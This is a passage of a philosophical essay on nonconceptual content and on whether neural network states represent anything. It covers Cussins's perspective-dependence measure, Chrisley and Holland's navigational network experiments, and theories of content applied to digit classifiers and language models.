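To explain the later stages, Cussins introduces a measure of how much an ability depends on where one starts. An animal might, for example, emerge from a manhole somewhere in a territory and have to find its way to a goal in reasonable time, without searching everywhere. Its zone of competence is the set of starting points from which it would succeed. Its perspective-dependence ratio is the size of this zone divided by the size of the whole territory. Despite the name, a low ratio means the ability depends heavily on perspective, and a ratio of 1 means it does not depend on perspective at all.

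If the territory is a square with sides of 100 metres, the goal is in the middle, and the animal can find the goal only when it can see it, from up to 10 metres away, then the zone is a circle of about 314 square metres and the ratio is about 0.03. If the animal also learns to recognise a landmark 10 metres from the goal, which it can see from the same distance, the zone becomes two overlapping circles and the ratio rises to about 0.05. Each new landmark extends the zone, as does skill in searching near the edge of a familiar area. At a ratio of 1, the animal can find the goal from anywhere in the territory, so no starting point is privileged.

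The generality constraint provides the connection with concepts. Suppose a creature can locate a certain place only by its thick, leafy woodland. Its sensitivity to the place then depends on the wood being there. If the wood were gone, the creature would not mistakenly think that the place is wooded, because it could no longer identify the place at all. The generality constraint requires a thinker to be able to separate the place from the property, and this creature cannot, which counts against describing its experience as representing that the place has a leafy wood. If it could also find the place by its damp, brown ground, the dependence would be only partial, and it could sometimes mistakenly think that the place is wooded. Cussins concludes that generality requires a high ratio, and that creatures can approach it by degrees.

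Cussins applies the measure to experience itself rather than to a mapped territory that the theorist takes for granted, and he treats abilities as trails through the features a creature encounters. He was once tempted to define a concept as content with a ratio of 1, but by 1992 he thought a second dimension was needed, which he calls stabilisation. When you think that John is angry, you may imagine him quivering, and when you think that Joan is angry, you may imagine her getting steamed up. Being able to find your way around both images doesn't explain how you attribute the same property to both people. You can do so because the word "angry" lets you treat a whole set of abilities as a single unit.

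The two dimensions can vary independently. People can recognise contorted bodily positions in themselves and others, and reliably get into them, without having a word for them. Stabilisation can also break down. Cussins once met a young Frenchman who said that his girlfriend, in her early twenties, was training to be a judge. Cussins thought the man had confused the word with "solicitor", but when he learned how French judges qualify, he had to rework his own understanding of what a judge is. He thinks concepts develop through repeated cycles of this sort, so objective thought is a way of moving between the two dimensions rather than a fixed end point.

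### Why a network

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cussins held that nonconceptual content belongs to persons, and that a connectionist architecture is its natural complement at the subpersonal level. On this view, a network could underlie such content in a creature, but Cussins is not committed to saying that every activation vector in the network has content of its own.

Chrisley argued for the match in more detail. In a symbolic system, associating one symbol with a sensation does not constrain what the system can associate with another symbol. The symbols for two places are either the same or different, and the programmer can attach any facts to either. By contrast, when a network represents places by activation vectors, the same weights tend to convert similar vectors into similar outputs, and it is difficult to train the network to respond to them very differently.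 What it learns about one place therefore spreads to places with similar vectors. Two vectors can also be more or less alike in their effects, so the network can be partway towards having a single representation of a place. Chrisley and Cussins both wanted to study that intermediate condition.

This is a reason to prefer networks as models of the transition, but it doesn't show that symbolic systems cannot make it. A programmer could write rules that work only along one route and add a procedure that merges two place symbols once they have led to the same results often enough. In a network, by contrast, intermediate stages arise without anyone designing them.

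Chrisley also argued, in *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994), that theorists need to know about machines of this kind even to say what nonconceptual contents are. Theorists usually specify a content with a "that"-clause, as in "she believes that the mug is full". The words in the clause express concepts such as *mug* and *full*. Chrisley holds that this method will not work for nonconceptual contents. He thinks specifying them requires ideas from robot design, because they are aspects of systems with bodies in particular surroundings.

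The force of Chrisley's argument depends on whether one accepts the state view or the content view. On the state view, a "that"-clause that captures an expert's belief can also capture a novice's experience. The argument works if the experience has a different kind of content, because the clause then gives that content a subject-predicate structure it lacks. Even so, Peacocke's scenario content avoids "that"-clauses without drawing on robotics. Robotics can offer a worked example in which one can examine every ability that a state supports.

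### The Connectionist Navigational Map

Chrisley introduced such an example in 1990, the Connectionist Navigational Map, a network that learns to predict what an agent would sense if it moved in a certain way. Cussins had treated growing navigational skill as a model case of representation becoming less dependent on perspective. Chrisley and Holland (1994), in *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology*, used the network to investigate when this happens. Their title refers to building artificial systems to clarify philosophical questions about how agents represent the world.

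The agent lives in a simulated grid of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell has a sensation, which is a string of four bits such as 1001. There are only 16 such strings for 81 cells, so many cells have the same sensation. The agent can move to any of the eight adjacent cells and always faces north. The network can't always predict the next sensation from the current one and the move, because moving north from two cells with the same sensation can lead to different sensations. It therefore needs to keep track of where the agent is.

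It does this with a location code, which is an activation vector over five units. Two mappings use the code:

- *T* takes a location code and a move and produces a new location code. It has nine input units (five for the location and four for the move), six hidden units and five output units.
- *D* takes a location code and produces a predicted sensation. Its five input units are the output units of *T*, and it has four output units.

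The code for a move has one unit each for north, south, east and west, and a diagonal move switches on two of them. *T*'s output also feeds back into its input for the next move, which makes this a simple recurrent network.

Suppose the agent is at home, whose location code is *a*, and the network has to predict what it would sense after going north and then east. This prediction is *D*(*T*(*T*(*a*, north), east)), which one works out from the inside:

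1. *T*(*a*, north) is a new code, *b*, for the cell north of home.
2. *T*(*b*, east) is another code, *c*, for the cell east of that one.
3. *D*(*c*) is the predicted sensation.

On Chrisley and Holland's map, the cell north of home has the sensation 1001 and the cell east of that one has 1010, so a correct network outputs 1010. It never produces 1001 on the way, because *T* needs only the code *b*, not the sensation that goes with it. The researchers also kept the agent's current sensation out of the network's input, so that the network would have to rely on its own codes.

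To gather training data, the agent makes a journey of about thirty moves that begins and ends at home, and stores the moves and the resulting sensations. The network starts with an arbitrary code for home and runs through the stored moves, using *T* to produce a code at each step. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to bring the predicted sensations closer to the recorded ones. After six rounds, or epochs, the codes that *T* produces have changed, so the procedure generates a new set of training examples and repeats. Nobody gives the network the correct location codes or indicates when the route has returned to a cell.

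David Rumelhart objected to this set-up, suggesting that real animals find their way largely by looking at where they are and that real places seldom look exactly alike. In reply, Chrisley and Holland imagine a speaker at a conference in Skövde, Sweden, whose colleagues redecorate the lecture theatre during a break so that it looks just like one in Brighton. The speaker would be puzzled on returning, but would not think he was in Brighton. People also recognise a room after someone has moved the projector. Both cases suggest that people do more than match sensations when they keep track of places, although Chrisley and Holland agree that much of cognition does not require this.

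### Holland's objection

In 1993 Chrisley reported that when a route crossed itself, the network often developed matching codes for the two visits to the same cell. What it had learned on the first visit about moving on from the cell then also applied on the second, so it could correctly predict the results of paths it had never taken. Chrisley took this as a sign that the network's representation of the cell was becoming more objective.

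In a 1994 master's thesis, Holland found that the effect was easy to reproduce, but that it also occurred for different cells that merely produced the same sensation. This follows from the property that made networks attractive. *D* must convert both codes into the same output, which is easiest if the codes are similar. The matching codes Chrisley saw might have been a by-product of this, in which case the network was tracking sensations rather than places.

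The joint paper accepts the point and responds by replacing the earlier measure of similarity and proposing a hypothesis about when a network will overcome the tendency Holland found.

The earlier measure was the geometric distance between codes. Chrisley and Holland argue that what matters is whether two codes have the same effects, which they call functional equivalence. To compare codes *a* and *b*, one first finds the distance between the sensations that *D* predicts from each. One then does the same for the sensations predicted after each of the eight moves, and takes the average of these eight distances. Functional equivalence is

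*F*(*a*, *b*) = −½ × (distance for the current cell + average distance for the eight neighbours).

The highest possible value of *F* is 0. If both codes lead to 1001 for the current cell and agree about every neighbour except one, where they lead to 1111 and 0100, the distance for that neighbour is √3, and *F* is about −0.11. Chrisley and Holland also used two simpler measures, the percentage of the eight neighbouring predictions that match completely and the percentage of individual bits that match. In this example, these are 87.5 and about 90.6 per cent.

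The change proved necessary because, on one route, one code was closer to a second code than to a third but functioned more like the third.

| Pair of codes | Geometric distance | Matching predictions | Matching bits | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer pair | 0.74 | 50% | 84.38% | −1.517 |
| More distant pair | 0.87 | 62.5% | 87.5% | −1.056 |

So the distances between a network's vectors don't show what the network treats as the same. Two codes can also be functionally equivalent and both wrong, since the measure compares predictions with each other and not with the map.

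On Chrisley and Holland's definition, the network represents a cell systematically if there is a location code such that, normally, that code or a functionally very similar one is active if and only if the agent is in the cell. They use "systematic" as a technical term and leave open how it relates to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's better-known argument about systematicity, which concerns the recombination of thoughts. Systematicity in Chrisley and Holland's sense comes in degrees. For two cells that share a sensation, they measure it as the average functional equivalence between codes for the same cell minus the average between codes for different cells. They doubt that the network could ever be completely systematic, because small differences between codes tend to grow with repeated applications of *T*.

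### Seven kinds of route

They hypothesized that the network would develop a systematic code for a cell only if the agent's encounters with that cell, and with others that resemble it, made such a code useful for reducing prediction errors. To test this, they chose two cells with the sensation 1001 and designed seven routes, each entering both cells four times. The routes differed in whether the agent entered and left each cell in one direction or several.

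The sensation north of one cell is 1111, and north of the other it is 0100. If the agent leaves both by going north, the cells need different codes, because the same code combined with the same move produces only one prediction. But if it always leaves the first by going north and the second by going east, one code will do for both. The researchers therefore expected that leaving in several directions would make the two cells' codes differ. They also expected that arriving from the same direction each time would keep the codes for any one cell similar, since similar inputs to *T* tend to produce similar outputs.

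The network learned its routes after an average of 16,330 epochs. In a few simulations it still made one or two errors, though none involved the two cells or their immediate neighbours. The table ranks the routes by how systematic their codes are, from most to least.

| Ways into each cell | Ways out of each cell | How the two cells compare | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
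| One | Several | Different way in | 1 | 2 |
| One | Several | Same way in | 2 | 1 |
| Several | Several | No constraint | 3 | 5 |
| One | One | Different ways in and out | 4 | 4 |
| One | One | Same ways in and out | 5 | 3 |
| Several | One | Same way out | 6 | 6 or 7 |
| Several | One | Different way out | 7 | 6 or 7 |

The broad prediction was correct. Routes with one way in and several ways out produced the most systematic codes, followed by routes with one way in and one way out, and then routes with several ways in and one way out. On this last kind of route, systematicity was sometimes negative, meaning that codes for different cells had more similar effects than codes for the same cell. Holland's problem was therefore real and depended on how the agent had explored.

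Two of the more specific predictions failed. Chrisley and Holland expected that entering the two cells from different directions would help keep the cells' codes distinct, but entering both from the same direction worked better. They also expected the route with several ways in and several ways out to do well, but it ranked near the bottom. They suggest that consistency among the codes for one cell affects the overall measure more than the difference between the codes for different cells.

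On the most successful routes, the network generalised perfectly about the two cells. The agent had left one of them four times, in a different direction each time, so the code from each visit had been trained with only one departure. Because the four codes were functionally equivalent, the network could also predict what would happen if the agent went south at a point where the route had gone east, so it had done more than memorise a list of moves. One of these routes also seemed to produce systematic codes for every cell on it, including cells the design had not targeted. However, Chrisley and Holland based this observation on a cluster analysis, which groups codes by geometric distance, and they had just shown that distance can mislead.

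The evidence is also limited because there was only one route of each kind, and all seven were on the same map, so some of the differences may be due to the particular routes. The generalisation extended only to new combinations of moves the agent had already made. For example, an agent might have gone from one cell to another by moving east, then south, then west, but never have made the direct move south. If it understood the layout, it would know that the direct move leads to the same cell. Chrisley and Holland regard testing for this knowledge as very significant, but leave it for future work.

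### Whether the experiment shows nonconceptual content

The experiment shows that a network can begin without a stable code for a place and acquire one because of how its agent moves around. Describing this as a transition from nonconceptual towards conceptual content assumes that the early codes have content. The measurements are not evidence for or against that assumption, because functional equivalence compares the effects of codes, and one could calculate it for any device that turns states and inputs into outputs.

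The claim that the network's output has content is easier to defend, because a predicted sensation can be right or wrong and training reduces the error. It is less clear what a location code represents when it is active in two different cells with the same sensation. It could represent the first cell and be mistaken in the second, or it could correctly represent a place where one senses 1001. Under the definition of systematicity, the code counts as an unsystematic representation of a cell, because the researchers know the map and are interested in cells. Chrisley and Holland say that even if talk of spatial representation turned out to be illicit, their work would still contribute to the study of how networks learn simple formal systems.

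If we grant that the codes have content, the results bear on what kind of content it is. An unsystematic code is tied to one visit on one route, and what the network can do with it on that visit doesn't carry over to the next, so it fails even the weak form of the generality constraint. A systematic code combines with moves that never followed it in training, so it has some of the independence from context that concepts have. We would expect the intermediate cases on Cussins's theory, and they are hard to describe if content must be either fully conceptual or absent.

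However, the network fits Cussins's theory less closely than it seems to. Cussins specifies nonconceptual content by abilities that are available to a subject in experience, and nobody claims that this network has experiences. His measure of perspective-dependence concerns reaching a goal, whereas the network only predicts sensations. It doesn't guide the agent in the experiment, because the journey ends before learning begins. It also has nothing that stabilises an ability as words do, so it could illustrate only one of the two dimensions that he thought necessary by 1992.

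Representing something objectively also requires more than representing it systematically. Chrisley and Holland count a way of representing as objective if, for example, it presents something as able to exist while nobody perceives it. A reliable code for a cell allows the network to predict what the agent would sense in places where it is not. The network could do this without representing those places as continuing to exist while the agent is elsewhere, and the experiment doesn't test whether it represents them that way.

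Defenders of nonconceptual content can find a stronger case in animals that do steer by their maps. In *Mapping content*, Schwartz and Fresco (2025) argue that the cognitive maps of mammals are nonconceptual. For the network, Chrisley's proposal about specification may be the more lasting contribution. One can give the significance of any of the network's codes without a "that"-clause, by listing the sensations the code leads to for the current cell and after each of the eight moves. The list captures everything that functional equivalence measures without attributing a concept of a place to the network. Whether it specifies a content or only describes a mechanism depends on what else a state must do to represent something.

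## Whether network states have content at all

The location codes in Chrisley and Holland's network can have nonconceptual content only if they have content at all. The same is true of the states of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Suppose a post office uses one to sort letters. The network receives a 28-by-28-pixel image as 784 brightness values and passes them through a hidden layer to ten output units, one for each digit. Someone has written a 7 with a very short top bar, so the output unit for 1 becomes the most active and the letter goes to the wrong house.

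It's not obvious that the network made a mistake, even though the post office did, because its units added and multiplied exactly as the weights required. If the network's states have no content, the only error is in how people interpreted the output. If they do have content, we also have to ask what it is about. The hidden vector depends on the pixels, the strokes they form, and the digit the writer meant. A state could be accurate about the pixels but wrong about the digit.

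Correlation alone answers neither question. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea says that one property carries correlational information about another if its presence changes the probability of the other. By this standard, hidden units carry information about many properties even before training, when their weights are random. Correlation also can't account for misrepresentation. If a hidden vector occurs with nearly all 1s and with short-barred 7s, it correlates with being either a 1 or a short-barred 7. The digit on the envelope is one or the other, so if content were just correlation, the vector would not misrepresent it. A theory of content therefore has to add a further condition, and critics doubt that networks meet any suitable one.

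### Detectors and relays

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, asks what a state has to do inside a system to work as a representation, a question he calls the job description challenge. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure is a pump, but can only tell us that it absorbs a chemical, which is what a sponge does. Ramsey thinks that many theorists of cognition make a similar mistake when they call a state a representation and then describe something that merely responds to one thing and causes another.

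His compass example separates what the needle indicates from how it serves as a representation. The needle indicates north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation because people consult it to find their way. Nobody consults the digit classifier's hidden units while it is running. The units respond to the image and affect the output, which makes them causal relays. A doorbell also has parts that respond reliably to a visitor's finger and make the bell ring. If that were enough for representation, there would be representations almost everywhere.

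One reply draws on Fred Dretske's theory, which holds that a state becomes a representation when it acquires its causal role *because* of what it indicates. Training strengthens the connections from a hidden unit to the output for 7 because the unit tends to be active when the image shows a 7. Nothing comparable happens inside a doorbell. Ramsey answers that Dretske has reduced representation to conditions that intuitively have nothing to do with it, since a relay is still a relay even if someone installed it for a good reason.

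A more promising reply is that describing the network as a set of relays leaves something unexplained. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same digits usually end up with quite different weights, yet both label the digits correctly, even in handwriting that was not in the training set. Either network's weights are enough to predict everything it will do, but they don't show what the two networks have in common or why they succeed with new images.

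### Clusters of activation vectors

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, builds a theory of content on these two facts. He rejects the assumption that single units have meanings from which larger patterns get theirs. In a colour-classifying network by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, for example, 96 input units encoded twelve measurements of reflected light as binary numbers of eight digits each. The activation of one such unit makes sense only as part of a number spread over eight of them. Shea proposes that the vehicles of content in a hidden layer are clusters of activation vectors. To find out what a cluster represents, one proceeds as follows:

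1. Keep the weights fixed, present the training images again, and record the hidden vector for each image that the network labels correctly.
2. Group together vectors that are close to one another and far from the rest. Each group is a cluster.
3. Look for a property that the images in a cluster share, that distinguishes them from images in other clusters, and that is causally or constitutively relevant to the correct label.
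4. Take activation in that cluster to represent that the current image has this property.

Closeness matters because, as Chrisley pointed out for location codes, nearby vectors tend to have similar effects.

Suppose our classifier had only two hidden units. Its vectors for correctly labelled 1s cluster around (0.1, 0.9), and those images all have a single upright stroke without a bar. Its vectors for correctly labelled 7s cluster around (0.8, 0.8), and those images all have a stroke with a bar across the top. The short-barred 7 produces the vector (0.2, 0.9), which is 0.1 from the centre of the first cluster and about 0.61 from the centre of the second. It therefore falls in the first cluster, which represents the image as having no bar. Since the image does have a bar, the hidden layer misrepresents it, and the output is wrong as a result. If the writer had left out the bar, the hidden layer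 would have represented the stroke correctly, and only the output digit would have been wrong.

In this case the hidden layer's content concerns strokes rather than pixels, because no single pattern of pixels is common to all the images in a cluster. Shea doesn't count a long list of alternative patterns as a common property, because such lists are not the kind of property that figures in natural laws. In another network the clusters might correspond to the digits themselves, or to a distinction that the designers never supplied. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to convert English spelling into speech sounds, developed separate clusters for vowels and consonants, although its training specified only individual sounds.

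Shea doesn't think every network has such content. To have it, a network must classify some new samples correctly, and the new samples must fall into the existing clusters because they share a task-relevant property with the training samples. He contrasts such a network with one in an often-told story, which learned to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks but failed on a new batch. In the original batch, the photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network had become sensitive to the light.

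In Shea's view, a cluster has a complete content, roughly "this has a bar", but no separate parts that stand for the object and the property. He compares this to feature-placing, as Cussins did, but unlike Cussins he gives the content a truth condition. His paper on representational development uses "non-conceptual representation" for such states, which have correctness conditions but no constituent structure. If he is right, even a simple classifier has nonconceptual content in this sense.

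However, the clusters have content only because the outputs do, and in this theory the outputs have content because the people who built the network interpret them as digits. Shea accepts this and adds that a naturalistic theory of the outputs' content could replace the appeal to the builders' intentions. Until we have such a theory, the hidden layer's error counts as one only by the builders' standard.

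### Covariation and correctness

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin doubt that any naturalistic theory could provide a standard of correctness. They call this difficulty the Hard Problem of Content, as Raleigh explains in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*. Hidden vectors vary with strokes on paper, as tree rings do with a tree's age. Such covariation is a fact about how often things go together, so it doesn't determine how the world has to be for a hidden vector to be correct. Hutto and Myin accept that people who use language have thoughts that can be true or false, which they trace to social practices in which people use public symbols and hold one another to norms. On their view, simpler organisms and parts of brains can be directed at things in their surroundings without having content.

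Raleigh is sympathetic to the idea that content originates in social practices, but he denies that this origin would rule out content in the parts of a system. He uses Daniel Dennett's example of an electronic calculator. Even if the numerals on its display have meaning only because people use them to do arithmetic, engineers explaining how the calculator works still find it very useful to identify the part that subtracts or the part that carries the one. The content of such parts is derivative, but derivative content can still be determinate, as it is in a printed sentence.

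This reply suits the digit classifier. Numerals are public symbols, and the classifier's training labels come from people who know how to use them, so the hidden vector for the short-barred 7 can be mistaken in the way a misprint can. The reply is a much weaker defence of the claim that the network has content independently of people, because the standard of correctness still comes from them.

Hutto and Myin also argue that content is redundant, because the physical and structural features of a mechanism already explain its behaviour. Raleigh points out that a similar worry arises for chemistry, biology and economics from the standpoint of fundamental physics, yet few people conclude that chemical explanations are spurious. This shows only that higher-level explanations can be genuine, and to show that explanations in terms of content are genuine, one still has to say what they add.

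### Functions fixed by training

Teleological theories of content, such as Ruth Millikan's, use evolved functions as a standard of correctness. A heart that stops pumping, for example, has failed whatever anyone thinks about it, because hearts evolved to pump. Networks haven't evolved, but training may give them functions too.

A digit classifier's training usually converts its ten outputs into probabilities that add up to 1 and then computes a loss for each image:

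loss = −ln(probability assigned to the correct label).

If the network gives the short-barred 7 a probability of 0.7 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 7, its loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training then changes the weights to lower the score for 1, with a strength of 0.7, and raise the score for 7, with a strength of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the probability for 7 later rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Over many images, the connections that remain are those that helped produce correct labels. One can therefore say that the network's function is to label digits correctly, much as the heart's function is to pump.

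Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) develops a general theory along these lines, in which content depends on a task function and an exploited relation. A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that has been stabilised by natural selection, by its contribution to an organism's survival, or by learning with feedback. An exploited relation is a correlation or structural correspondence between the system's internal states and the world that directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. A relation does not qualify if it merely accompanies another relation that explains this.

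Under the theory, the error on the envelope is the network's own only if three conditions hold. Training must have stabilised the correct labelling of digits. The correlation between the hidden cluster and barless strokes must help explain how the network usually succeeds. The cluster must also be active on this occasion, although the stroke has a bar. No user needs to interpret the output at the time. The theory also allows different states of the same network to have different contents. An output concerns the digit because success consists in matching the digit. The hidden cluster concerns the stroke, and a state in an earlier layer might concern the brightness of a small patch of pixels, if its correlation with that brightness explains its contribution.

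One difficulty is that training compares the outputs with labels that people supplied. If the annotators looked only at the images, the network may have acquired the function of predicting what annotators would say, not what writers meant. Training barely distinguishes these two standards because they give the same result for most digits. But if most annotators would take the short-barred 7 on the envelope for a 1, the output is correct by their standard and wrong by the writer's. One could choose between the standards by asking which of them explains why the network succeeds, but that requires already having decided what counts as success.

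Another difficulty is that functions of this kind depend on history. A computer fault could, by chance, fill the memory with exactly the weights of the trained classifier. The accidental network would label every image the same way, including the one on the envelope, but no training would have stabilised anything, so on a strictly historical theory it makes no error. Shea defends the role of history by arguing that it helps explain why we attribute content at all. Someone who thinks that two physically identical networks must be equally right or wrong will reject the theory.

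A critic might also say that the standard still comes from people, because they chose the task and the labels. But a standard can come from someone else and still apply to the learner. A teacher chooses what to correct, and the mistakes are still the pupil's. The comparison is imperfect, since a pupil has thoughts before the lesson begins. Of the theories considered so far, the teleological ones best support the claim that the network itself was wrong about the 7.

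### Structural correspondence

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Similarly, relations among a network's states may correspond to relations among things in the world. Ramsey thinks this is the only sort of representation that a mechanical or biological system can contain without anyone to interpret it, so a network that used its states as a map would meet his job description challenge.

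Correspondence alone is not enough for content. For any group of related things, one can pair each thing with a state and define a matching relation among the states. Egan remarks in *How to Think about Mental Content* that such mappings are easy to come by. Shea therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. The relation among the states must affect processing, and it must correspond to a relation that matters for the task. His main example is the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells are active when the rat is in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat can use these connections to plan a route.

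In a digit classifier, distances between hidden vectors might correspond to similarities in the shapes of digits. A vector for a 7 that lies among the vectors for 1s would then be in the wrong place. But if the output layer responds only to which side of a boundary a vector falls on, the distances have little effect on the network's output, and the error is better described as putting the 7 in the wrong cluster.

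Chrisley and Holland's navigational network is a stronger candidate for having content. When its codes are systematic, the transitions between them correspond to moves on the grid, and the network's predictions depend on those transitions. Training rewards accurate predictions, so the correspondence can also be judged against a task. On Shea's later theory, a code that led to the wrong neighbours could therefore misrepresent where a cell is in relation to others. That description goes beyond a list of the code's effects, which would not specify whether those effects match the layout of the grid.

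### "As if" content

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle held that only states that are conscious, or could become so, have real intentionality, or aboutness, of their own. He distinguished this from "as if" intentionality. People call a dry lawn thirsty, for example, but it doesn't literally want water. If behaving as though it did were enough for real intentionality, water running downhill would count as trying to reach the bottom. If Searle is right, the classifier's hidden states are about strokes only in the way that a lawn is thirsty. A theory like Tye's, which explains consciousness in terms of content, would then have the order of explanation backwards.

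McDowell made a similar distinction for a different reason in *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994). When a frog sees a fly, a scientist may say that signals from its eye tell its brain about the fly. McDowell thought that only the frog is in touch with its surroundings, while the parts of its nervous system merely react to one another. He accepted that describing those parts as if they had content is useful and perhaps indispensable to science, but he did not accept that the description is literally true.

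One can reply that describing network states as having content is useful enough to need an explanation. Identifying what a cluster responds to lets us predict which new digits a network will get wrong, whereas calling a dry lawn thirsty tells us nothing new about it. McDowell could accept this and still ask whether successful prediction requires the states to literally have content.

Egan tries to explain the usefulness without the literal content. She distinguishes mathematical from cognitive content. In David Marr's theory of vision, a filter early in the visual system computes a mathematical function of the light intensities in an image, which helps an organism detect edges. The filter's inputs and outputs represent numbers, which would be the same if the filter were part of an auditory system. They also represent light and edges, and this is their cognitive content. Theorists assign it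 to show how computing the function helps the organism see. Egan calls this an intentional gloss, meaning that it helps people understand the theory but isn't part of it.

Theorists cannot assign just any cognitive content to a state, because the system must use the state in a way that helps with the task. But many candidates usually remain. When a frog snaps at a fly, its visual state can equally be described as representing a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks it's pointless to look for the single correct answer. She imagines a device whose states correlate with edges on Earth and with shadows on a planet where light behaves differently. A textbook for both planets could say that the states represent "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows, but readers on Earth would find this less helpful for understanding how they see edges.

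Many people in continental Europe write a 1 with a long upstroke, which Americans can mistake for a 7. The same image could therefore be a 7 written in Chicago or a 1 written in Berlin. If the same network labels it a 1 in both cities, its weights, hidden vector and output are identical, but the output is wrong only in Chicago. In Egan's account, a device misrepresents when it computes its usual function and thereby fails at the cognitive task. The network made no mathematical error in either city, as it would have if, for example, a faulty chip had added two numbers incorrectly.

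Egan can also explain success with new images. Her theory proper includes facts about the environment, such as the fact that sharp changes in light often mark the boundaries of objects. For the classifier, one such fact would be that people write most 7s with a bar. That fact and the function the network computes together explain why it labels unfamiliar 7s correctly. The explanation mentions bars, but it doesn't obviously require the hidden states to be *about* bars. Shea thinks that representing consists in exploiting such a correlation to perform a task function. He and Egan could agree on every fact about the classifier and still disagree about whether its content is real.

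### Deep learning without representations

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, reject the usual view that deep networks learn representations. They compare networks with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Someone who builds a Turing machine decides what each symbol stands for, but nobody does this for a network's hidden units. Beckmann and colleagues think that researchers who say the network has learned its own symbols are reading the older theory of mind back into it. The network's activations don't decompose into steps that operate on symbols.

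Beckmann and colleagues expect engineers to object that they can take the activations from one layer of a trained network, called an embedding, and use them successfully in another task. They reply that each embedding corresponds to one particular image, not to a general property, and that the image can't be recovered perfectly from it. On their view, the embedding is a representation for the engineer who chose to use it.

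Beckmann and colleagues propose an account based on phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience, in place of one based on representations. Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that a blind man who is used to his cane perceives *with* it, through habit, rather than inferring the shape of things from pressure on his hand. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training a network is like forming a habit. A network trained only on upright faces fails when the faces are upside down, much as people find inverted faces strange. They argue that if the network had translated the faces into symbols, it could simply have reversed the rotation. They would presumably say that the classifier has a good grip on ordinary digits and a poor one on short-barred 7s.

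Their arguments work best against symbols of the kind found in a Turing machine, but the theories of content discussed above don't require such symbols. Each digit has its own hidden vector, but many vectors fall in the same cluster, and the cluster corresponds to a general property. A representation doesn't have to preserve everything about what it represents. The height of a thermometer's column indicates the temperature, even though one can't reconstruct the weather from it. Their method also sets aside questions about the external world, so it is poorly suited to showing that network states fail to represent that world. A more serious objection is that a pattern may be informative only to the engineer. Answering it requires showing that later layers of the network use the information too.

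### Language models and the world

A language model trained only on text has never received an image of a 7. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how its vectors could be about anything outside language without human interpreters giving them meaning. They illustrate the difficulty with a version of a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways. It has never connected the signal for "coconut" with coconuts, so its replies seem to have no meaning apart from what the castaways read into them.

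Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is mistaken about language models, and give two arguments based on the functions that training establishes. The more direct argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Developers often use people's preferences between outputs, and people may prefer factually accurate ones. Such training can favour internal states that track the world, because those states lead to accurate outputs. The other argument is that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. Some texts contain implicit tasks whose success depends on more than words, and in limited domains a model may acquire internal states that track what the task is about.

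They don't claim that such models understand anything, and they argue that neither cameras nor a body is necessary or sufficient for this kind of grounding. The fine-tuning argument faces the same difficulty as the digit labels. People reward answers that seem true to them, so the function that results may be to produce convincing answers. The argument is strongest where the raters can check the facts, because the convincing answers are then mostly the correct ones.

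Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether the algorithms in these models work entirely by memorising text and looking up likely continuations, or partly by processing representations as biological minds do. Yetman argues for the second and defends techniques for investigating the representations. This resembles Shea's argument from new handwriting, since a device that only looked up stored digits could not identify one written in a new hand. But evidence against pure look-up shows that a model processes information in a more general way, and one still needs a theory of content to say what the information is about.

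Iwan Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that structural correspondence is insufficient by itself to ground such content. Suppose the relations among a model's vectors for cities match the distances between the cities. This match could ground content about cities if the model exploited it in a way that explained its success at a task. But a text-only model's tasks seem to consist of producing text. If success means only predicting the next word, the relevant correspondence may be with patterns in what people write about cities. Williams treats this as a challenge for the structural account to overcome, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's appeal to standards beyond language is one possible response.

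### Decoding and intervening

Researchers often look for representations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activation vectors. If a probe can predict from the digit classifier's hidden vectors whether the writer used a thick pen, the vectors carry information about pen thickness. But thickness affects the pixels, so traces of it may remain in the hidden layer even if the network doesn't use them to produce its output. A powerful probe may even compute the property itself from scattered traces. Successful decoding therefore shows only a correlation, which is generally agreed not to be enough for content.

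In an intervention, researchers change a network's activation vector and observe the effect on its output. If the output changes from 1 to 7 when they alter the part that indicates a bar, the network was using that part, whereas it probably wasn't using the part that indicates thickness if altering it has no effect. Interventions can also mislead, because an artificial vector may be unlike any that the network normally produces. They are most convincing when the output changes as one would expect if the represented fact had been different.

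Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) did both in *Emergent World Representations*, which has become a standard example. They trained a transformer on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They then used probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained network and about 26.2 per cent of the time on an untrained network with random weights, so even the untrained network preserved a good deal of decodable information.

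The researchers next altered the activations so that the probe's reading of one square changed, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position after the intervention, against 2.68 when the activations were left alone. In positions that no sequence of legal moves could produce, for which the network could not have memorised the right moves, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network's predictions therefore depended on something that works like a record of the board.

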